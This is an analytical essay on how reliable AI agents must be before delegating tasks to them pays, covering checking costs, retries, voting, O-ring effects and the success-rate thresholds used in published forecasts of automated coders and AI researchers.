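The same agent needs to succeed 52.5% of the time if an unnoticed failure costs twice as much as the work, about 99% if it costs 100 times as much, and about 99.9% if it costs 1,000 times as much.

METR wrote in January 2026 that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating if reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. It gave no calculation, but by the formula above, 98% fits a task where an unnoticed failure costs about 48 times as much as the work. METR also warned that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. This warning is right for work nobody can check cheaply. Where checking is cheap and dependable, a 50% success rate already cuts the cost of the work in the example by 35%.

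People fail too, and their failures also cost L. If a person fails a fraction e of the time, the agent needs only

p > 1 − e − (H − c) ÷ L

If people succeed at a task 99% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 98% when L is 100H and 98.9% when L is 1,000H. However large the loss, the agent never needs a higher success rate than the person's. A forecaster who demands 99.9% because failures are expensive is therefore assuming that people come close to 99.9%.

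Most real checking lies between the two extremes. If a checker catches a share s of failures, handing over pays when

p > 1 − (H − c − v) ÷ (sH + (1 − s)L)

The table keeps the same costs for the agent and the checking, and assumes that people don't fail.

| Loss from an unnoticed failure | No checking | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 99% | Checker catches all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10H | 90.5% | 55% | 22% | 15% |
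| 100H | 99.05% | 92% | 57% | 15% |
| 1,000H | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92% | 15% |

At a loss of 100H, improving the checker from 90% to 99% lowers the success rate needed from 92% to 57%. On the curves used earlier to calculate delays, the gap between those two success rates corresponds to about three to four doublings of task length, or 10 to 14 months at the November 2026 pace.

### What checking costs

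Checking an agent's work can take up much of the time it saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on real tasks from 44 occupations. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's version. Review took 27% as long as doing the task, and the break-even success rate was about 28%.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how experts' speed would change if they tried a model once, reviewed the result and did the task themselves when it was not good enough. They counted a model's work as good enough when graders preferred it to the expert's. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons and would have made the experts slower. o4-mini won 29% and would have made them about 2% faster. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them 12% faster.

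Lijo (2026) pointed out in *Counting the Bandages* that even a perfect model could not make the experts much more than 3.6 times as fast while they still reviewed everything. GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times as fast as the experts did, but experts can get near that speed-up only when an agent is reliable enough for them to skip the review. Passing the break-even rate therefore means much less than the phrase "agents can do the work" suggests.

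The success rate for skipping a check is also higher than the rate for replacing a person. If a reliable check is available, leaving it out pays only when

p > 1 − v ÷ (L − H)

If v is 0.10H and L is 100H, skipping the check is cheaper only above a 99.9% success rate. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time would cost less than an error-free person even if nobody checked its work, but checking would lower the total cost further.

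Showing that an agent has reached such a rate also requires checking its work. For 99.9%, that means checking about 3,000 results without finding a failure. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Once the error rate falls below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves, but showing that the rate is that low takes 352 results without a failure.

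Lijo also calculated how much a worker who knows the agent's error rate should check. The worker spends less time checking as the agent improves, so about 0.85% of finished tasks contain an error until the agent's own error rate falls below that level. Until then, each tenfold cut in the agent's errors saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per task but makes the finished work no more accurate. This result holds only roughly under different assumptions about how people find errors.

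An overstated success rate makes this worse. Lijo had one AI model review short briefs on company accounts, with instructions that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error would lose ten hours. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer was told this rate, it caught every wrong figure. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief, but the errors it missed lost 135 minutes per brief. The experiment tested only one model, so it is weak evidence about people, but a firm that believed a vendor's claim of 97% success when the true rate was 70% would face the same tradeoff.

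### Four kinds of work

The rates in this table are rough, because the loss from a failure varies widely within each kind of work.

| Work | Cost of checking | Cost of an unnoticed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with good tests | Very low | Often small, since a team can undo the change | Low, if the tests catch the fault |
| Customer service | Under a cent for an automatic check that misses many failures | A wrong refund or cancellation | About 80% to 90%, if a failure costs ten times as much as the call |
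| Briefs on company accounts | 27 minutes for a 90-minute job | Ten hours, in Lijo's example | About 30% with full checking, 95.5% to skip it |
| Medical diagnosis | Another doctor's time | Possibly a life | About the doctor's own rate |

Code is the easiest case, but even there the time saved varies. In studies that Lijo reviewed, developers finished a small, well-defined task 56% faster with an AI assistant, while experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with early-2025 tools. A follow-up by METR in late 2025 found an 18% time saving among returning developers, but there were only nine of them and METR warned that the sample might be skewed. Tests are easy to run, but they miss some faults. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that, on three sets of programming problems, wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. A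 success rate that is safe with today's agents may therefore be safe with more capable ones only if the tests improve.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested customer service agents on simulated retail requests and used a second call to the same model to check their final messages. The check rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the right ones, and it added less than a cent per request. It saved more than its computing cost if accepting a wrong result cost more than about two cents, but that figure leaves out the cost of dealing with the correct work it rejected.

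If a failure costs ten times as much as having a person handle the request, Zhang and colleagues' check would lower the required success rate from 90.5% to about 82%, even after counting the correct results that a person would redo unnecessarily. But the agents succeeded only about 40% of the time. The check also came after the agent had acted, so a rejected result could leave a refund or cancellation in place. For such actions, a check gives its full benefit only if it comes before the agent acts.

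Field evidence also fits the formula that allows for human error, in which an agent's advice has to be better to help a better worker. In a 2025 study that Lijo cites, less-skilled customer-service staff resolved 30% more requests per hour with AI help, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled staff gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Unchecked AI help can save time but increase errors. In one study, consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes, while those with GPT-4 and some training in using it were right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes. Lijo calculated that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. That is longer than the task itself, but most bad business advice would do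 much more harm than 47 minutes of lost work.

Medicine has the opposite trade-off. In a 2025 study, doctors using AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning. Slower work can be worthwhile when mistakes are this expensive. In GDPval, which covers many occupations, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, or a little under 2% of all its entries. This category included wrong diagnoses and dangerous advice. If each such mistake cost 100H and nobody caught it, the average loss would be 1.8H per task, more than it would cost to have a person do the work.

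A commenter on the *METR Time Horizons* post pointed out that some attempts, such as moving a large ship, are expensive even when they succeed. For such tasks, c in the formula is close to H, so the agent must succeed nearly every time even if checking is free and perfect.

### Buying nines with retries

If a checker can recognise a correct result, an agent can simply try again until it produces one. After n independent attempts,

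success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and every 3.3 further attempts cut the chance of failure tenfold. It needs two attempts on average, so at the costs used above, retrying until it succeeds costs 0.30H. In theory, retrying removes the wait of roughly three years or more between 50% and 99.9% reliability.

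Real attempts are not independent. Iyengar looked at a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that solved 27% of maths problems on a single attempt. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96%. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. GPT-5 likewise failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. Iyengar also found that two different models tended to fail on the same problems, so trying a second model often doesn't help either.

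The checker sets another limit. For tasks of equal difficulty, however many attempts the agent makes,

highest odds of success = p ÷ (1 − p) × (share of right results accepted ÷ share of wrong results accepted)

If the agent succeeds half the time and the checker accepts 95% of right results and 5% of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted result is right can't exceed 19 to one, or a 95% chance. To reach 99.9%, the checker must accept fewer than one in 1,000 wrong results. With retries, therefore, much of the required reliability has to come from the checker instead of the agent. Zhang and colleagues' customer-service check, which accepted 83% of right results and 39% of wrong ones, would raise a 50% success rate only to about 68%.

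Retries also require that a failed attempt do no lasting harm, which rules them out for driving.

### Why votes fall short

Where no checker exists, developers often ask several models and take the majority answer. If the models made independent mistakes and were right more often than not, large enough panels would be nearly perfect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation r between the models' errors, a panel of k models is worth

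effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli measured the correlation between models, r, at 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so the gap may be smaller on questions with clear answers.

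Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Better voting methods can't help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, so no system that picks one of their answers could score above 94.8% on that set. The usual statistical model, which uses only the correlations between pairs of models, predicted less than half as many shared failures. With only 17 such problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Faulty problems could explain some of these failures, but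 a ceiling near 95% is well below 99%.

Choosing models that fail on different questions slightly reduces a panel's wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks. On one hard general-knowledge test, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions, far short of the tenfold cut needed to add a nine of reliability (for example, to go from 90% to 99%). The largest fall on any benchmark was 4.3 per 100, but on that benchmark the panels also gave fewer correct answers because they left more questions unanswered.

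### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well in one setting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond about six disks.

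Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves and made a separate call to the model for each. Every call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a call is right a fraction p of the time and the errors are independent, a lead of k votes gives

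odds of choosing the right move = (p ÷ (1 − p))^k

A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors over the million-move puzzle. If the model instead votes on each move until one answer leads by three votes, the odds of a correct move rise from 999 to one to about a billion to one, and the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. Voting multiplies the number of nines in the per-move success rate, here from three to nine, whereas retrying adds to it. Voting does not help a model that is right half the time.

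Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The strategy was in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move had one correct answer in a fixed format, so the program could count identical votes. The position of the disks contained all the information the next call needed. No vote had any effect until the system chose a move.

The errors were also nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. The system discarded very long or badly formatted answers, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning and to cause repeated errors on the same move. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

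Few office projects have these features. Two agents asked to write a market analysis will produce different reports, so there are no identical answers to count, and a failure to understand the client will probably affect every vote. Meyerson and colleagues left finding the right strategy, as opposed to carrying it out, to future work. They also left open whether important problems can be split into small enough steps. The method's cost grows exponentially with the number of decisions in each vote, so larger steps quickly make it unaffordable. The experiment is good evidence that a long task can succeed despite a high error rate per step, provided that somebody can define and compare the steps.

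### One weak step

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes work in which one bad step ruins the rest. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a step makes up one-hundredth of the work and an unnoticed error in it spoils the whole product, L is at least 100H. The break-even formula then gives a required success rate of about 99% for an unchecked agent, even on that small step.

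*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, a product's quality equals the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which also makes those tasks more valuable. Workers can therefore earn more under partial automation. Automation may also come in jumps even if machines improve smoothly, because a firm may gain only by automating several tasks together. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same name (2026), took the result as a further sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse.

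In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) reached a different conclusion about which steps people will keep. They also modelled a job as a series of interdependent steps, but let AI carry out several in a row as a "chain". A firm may then give AI a step that people do better, because it comes between steps that AI does well.

Suppose a job has three steps, each of which costs H by hand. The agent costs 0.05H per step, a full check costs 0.40H whether it covers one step or all three, and the agent tries again until its work passes. It succeeds 95% of the time at the first and last steps but only 40% of the time at the middle one. If the agent does all three steps and a person checks once at the end, the job costs 1.52H, although each attempt succeeds only 36% of the time. If a person does the middle step, the job costs 1.95H, because the agent's first and last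 steps then need separate checks. The job costs more this way even though the middle step, taken alone, is cheaper by hand than with the agent (H versus 1.13H).

Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in existing AI use, where a step was more likely to be done by AI if the steps next to it were too. Chaining depends on the final check catching errors from any step. Without that check, the three success rates multiply and the O-ring argument applies in full.

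## Which thresholds do published forecasts use?

Anyone forecasting when agents will take over a job has to decide how reliable the agents must be, since a firm may do well with an agent that often fails if it can check the work and have the agent try again. Few published forecasts explain that decision. The best-documented ones use an 80% success rate, partly because METR publishes a figure for it, and several of the newest set no success rate.

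### AI 2027's superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when the scenario's key event will happen. That event is a leading AI company having a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast and at far lower cost. The forecast's simpler method starts from METR's 80% horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and extends it until it is long enough for a superhuman coder.

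Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it would need an 80% horizon of six months on real work. He raised that to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and the people METR timed were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, arguing that METR's own contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

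They agreed on a success rate of 80%. Lifland reasoned that an AI with the same mix of strengths as the human workforce would score a little below 50%, because METR sets a task's length from successful human attempts only. But AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than people's. An AI that succeeds at 40% of tasks at human speed and cost would reach only 45% to 50% with ten times as long, because it can't do the remaining tasks at all. To cover those gaps, present systems might need a success rate above 90%. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to be more even and settled on 80%, which "seems roughly right" and allowed the use of METR's data.

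Lifland and Jurkovic left uncertainty about the success rate out of their model because a forecaster can express a stricter rate as a longer task. On METR's curve, with the slopes used earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, going from 80% to 99% takes about five doublings of task length. Requiring 99% on Jurkovic's tasks is therefore like requiring 80% on tasks of nearly four working years. That is less than half of Lifland's 10 years, so the two forecasters disagreed about task length by more than the five or so doublings between 80% and 99%.

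Both forecasters got a median date of 2027 from this method, although their targets differed by a factor of 83. A second method started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for the remaining obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. It also required 80% success, initially on tasks of about a month. It gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for factors outside the models, were 2030 and 2028 respectively. In May 2025 Lifland corrected several modelling choices, and the medians moved to February 2029 for the first method and March 2030 for the second.

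Progress has been a little slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo (a co-author of *AI 2027*) and others replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive. The project later defined this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model still extends METR's 80% horizon, but it also accounts for limits on computing power and for the effect of AI on AI research.

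The choice of an 80% threshold affected the forecast. The new model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the old one, and 0.6 years of that difference came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. They noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had done well at the 50% threshold, which the model does not use.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

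Lifland required an 80% horizon of 125 years. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project update, Lifland said his requirement differed from Kokotajlo's partly because Kokotajlo thought a lower success rate was enough. Both quote an 80% horizon, so this disagreement about reliability appears as a difference in length. METR warned in January 2026 that nobody knows what a three-year horizon would mean in practice, since METR's tasks involve no collaboration or feedback from a manager.

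By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in horizons too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers:

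months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 21 months, or May 2028. After weighing all the methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

Uplift needs no separate success rate, because an agent speeds engineers up less when its work needs long checks or frequent repairs. Its weakness is that the starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR trial found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the uplift in August was 1.2, the formula gives May 2029, a year later.

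### Cotra and Greenblatt on 50% horizons

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at 50% success. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that figure because recent progress had been faster.

In March Cotra replaced an earlier forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably.

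Both guesses are hard to score because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If Faisal's report of a working week in November describes a 50% horizon, the January forecast was too low, since 40 hours was the top of its likely range. The March guess may be too high, because a 40-hour horizon in November that doubled every 3.6 months would not reach 100 hours until spring 2027.

Cotra also suggested that long horizons may matter less than they seem, because most projects that take a person months are bundles of shorter tasks. Agents that "consistently" finish 80-hour tasks might then make steady progress on projects of any size. That progress would depend heavily on how reliable the agents are. A six-month project might split into twelve such tasks. If nobody catches failures, agents that succeed at 50% of tasks would complete all twelve in one of every 4,096 projects. Agents that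 succeed at 80% would do so in 7% of projects, and agents that succeed at 99% in 89%. Cotra doubted that the idea would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also tracks the 50% horizon. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that an eight-hour horizon had seemed possible by then. GPT-5's horizon was nearly two doublings short of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

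Greenblatt's 2026 update for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gives time horizons at two success rates for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be years to decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. Even the gap between three working days and two working years is more than seven doublings, about twice what GPT-5's slope implies. Readers would think software engineering was nearly automated if they saw only the 50% figure, and that agents still needed daily supervision if they saw only the 90% figure. Greenblatt also raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

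### Forecasts that set no success rate

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses 99% to mean the share of research tasks that AI takes over, not a success rate. Automating a share f of the tasks makes human labour 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as productive, so 99% automation makes it 100 times as productive. The model does not specify how often AI must succeed at a task for the task to count as automated.

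Kwa built the model because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and depends too heavily on time horizons. Kwa's model has eight parameters. It assumes that AI never automates everything and that extra work on automated tasks can't replace work on the tasks people still do. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

The AI Futures Project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also stops using a success rate. It forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. The largest reason for the change in the forecasts was METR's assessment of how much Anthropic's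 progress had sped up. The simple methods the update lists extrapolate researchers' reported speed-up, the share of tasks at each level of automation, and AI's skill at choosing research directions.

Such definitions do imply a success rate, because no company would prefer AI researchers whose undetected mistakes cost more than the AI saves. But the rate depends on how well the company checks the work and how well its human researchers perform, and nobody has measured either.

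Company goals are vaguer about reliability. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project update lists Sam Altman's date for an AI researcher at OpenAI as March 2028 and Dario Amodei's date for a "virtual colleague" as 2026. Neither entry includes a success rate. OpenAI's "research intern" goal, which the company declared met in September, had no minimum success rate either.

Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which leaves open whether the AI must succeed at them as often as people do.

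Wording alone can shift such forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although doing every task seems to include doing every occupation.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Part of that delay may be the time it takes AI to go from doing something sometimes to doing it reliably. At the November 2026 pace, going from 50% to 80% success takes six to nine months.

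### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | What arrives | Task length | Success rate | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025: Lifland | Superhuman coder | 10 years on METR's scale | 80% | 2027 from horizons, 2030 overall |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025: Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 80% | 2027 from horizons, 2028 overall |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 1 year | 80% | Mid-2028 |
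| AI Futures Project, April 2026: Lifland | Automated Coder | 125 years | 80% | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | None for uplift or revenue | None for uplift or revenue | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | None | None | 2027 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks automated | None | None | 2032 |
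| Cotra, January 2026 | Software tasks | 24 hours | 50% | End of 2026 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Software tasks that are easy to check | Years to decades | 50% | End of 2026 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | The same tasks | Hours or days | 90% | End of 2026 |
| Altman | AI researcher | None | None | March 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | None | None | 65% chance before 2028 |

### How much a stricter rate delays each forecast

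If every doubling takes the same time, a stricter success rate costs the same number of months wherever the target lies. In *AI 2027*'s accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a starting doubling time d, n doublings then take

months = d × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

The table applies both rules to Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. It uses five doublings to go from 80% to 99% and nine to reach 99.9%, and leaves out the forecasters' other adjustments, including the effect of AI on research.

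| Target and growth | Months to 80% | Extra months for 99% | Extra months for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, steady | 73 | 23 | 41 |
| 10 years, accelerating | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 months, steady | 45 | 23 | 41 |
| 1.5 months, accelerating | 29 | 6 | 10 |

With steady growth, requiring a 99% success rate delays either target by almost two years. With accelerating growth, it delays the 10-year target by only about three months, because horizons are doubling very quickly by then. Unless there is an error floor, all horizons then become infinite 45 months after the start, so no success rate, however strict, could delay the 10-year target by more than eight months.

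Lifland's run of the full AI Futures Model shows the same pattern. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and Kokotajlo's other settings, raising the required 80% horizon from one year to 125 years moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from October 2028 to December 2029. The seven extra doublings added 14 months, or two months each. Raising the required reliability from 80% to 99%, which is equivalent to about five doublings, would therefore add 10 to 14 months in this model, compared with 23 months if the doubling time stayed constant.

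The size of the acceleration is the least certain part of these forecasts. According to METR's note, changing the parameter that controls it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that a steady exponential put the date five years later, in 2034, or in 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months. A forecaster who doubts the acceleration should therefore expect a later date and a longer delay for each extra nine of reliability.

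Greenblatt's two horizons suggest that the delay from a stricter threshold could be even longer. The 50% and 90% horizons are seven doublings apart, which implies a slope of about 0.43. On that slope, going from 80% to 99% takes about 11 doublings instead of five, or about four years if growth stays steady at 4.5 months per doubling. However, Greenblatt's figures describe work that is unusually easy to check, and the slope on METR's tasks is steeper.

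Kwa's model has a different threshold, the share of tasks automated, and it turns out to be very sensitive. Its curve has the same form as METR's:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E₅₀)^v

Here E is effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, and E₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half of the tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation multiplies the left side by ten, so effective compute must grow by a factor of about 30 to 16,000, depending on v. With every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range, the equations give 90% automation in early 2029, 99% in early 2033 (close to the published median) and 99.9% in about 2037. Each additional nine takes about four years, even though AI speeds up the research, because the model rules out accelerating capabilities and assumes that growth in computing power and staff slows after 2029.

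A stricter success rate would lower this model's starting point, the share of research tasks AI has automated. Kwa assumed that this share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. If counting only the tasks AI did dependably reduced it to 10%, the date for 99% automation would move from early 2033 to about 2036.

### The case for a low threshold

Forecasters of AI research have a good reason to accept a reliability threshold of 50% or 80%. Researchers can run code, compare results and discard failed attempts, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. Kokotajlo also argues that agents reach escape velocity once they can improve themselves faster than their tasks get longer, after which the final requirement stops mattering. Lifland admitted to not fully understanding this argument.

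Recent events support part of this case. In October, OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The two companies may differ, but agents that often fail do seem able to speed up research.

Speeding up research can take much less reliability than replacing researchers. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, a person can check its result perfectly in 3% of the time the task takes by hand, and the agent's running time doesn't delay anyone. If the person redoes every failed task, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.03 + 1 − p). If the agent instead retries until it passes, and its attempts are independent, the speed-up is p ÷ 0.03.

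| Success rate | Speed-up if a person redoes failures | Speed-up if the agent retries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 17 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 27 |
| 98% | 20 | 33 |

Kokotajlo requires an Automated Coder to provide a 20-fold speed-up. Agents would need a 98% success rate to do this if people had to redo the failures, but only 60% if retries worked. So a low threshold is defensible where retries work and checks are quick. If each check took 10% of the task's time and people checked everything, the speed-up could not exceed 10-fold at any success rate.

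Real agents often fail the same task every time, which moves their results closer to the column where a person redoes the work. Halstead also suggested that models' judgment and alignment may improve more slowly than their technical skill and become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder. A false but plausible finding is much harder to catch than code that crashes.

### The case for a high threshold

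Wide economic use is a harder test, because much office work has no easy and dependable check. Karpathy's forecast of a decade and Naam's criticism of benchmark forecasts both rest on a similar worry that a good demonstration is a long way from dependable work.

The forecasts above contain little information about this. The AI Futures Project's most demanding milestone short of superintelligence is an AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader objected that "virtually" leaves the threshold undefined, since 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. Lifland and colleagues now give this milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, within about a year of the Superhuman AI Researcher. They are therefore forecasting that expert-level reliability across all office work will follow research automation within months.

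Two arguments support that bet. An agent that takes over a job never needs a higher success rate than the person it replaces. And if agents speed up AI research first, the remaining improvements will come sooner. Doubling the pace of progress would shorten the gap between 80% and 99% reliability from about a year and a half to about nine months.

Both replies have limits. Matching people is a high standard in jobs such as accounting or medicine, where organisations already review important work, because agents have to match the error rate that remains after review. Faster research also doesn't speed up evidence collection at the same rate, because a firm still has to test agents on its own invoices and start again if a new model behaves differently.
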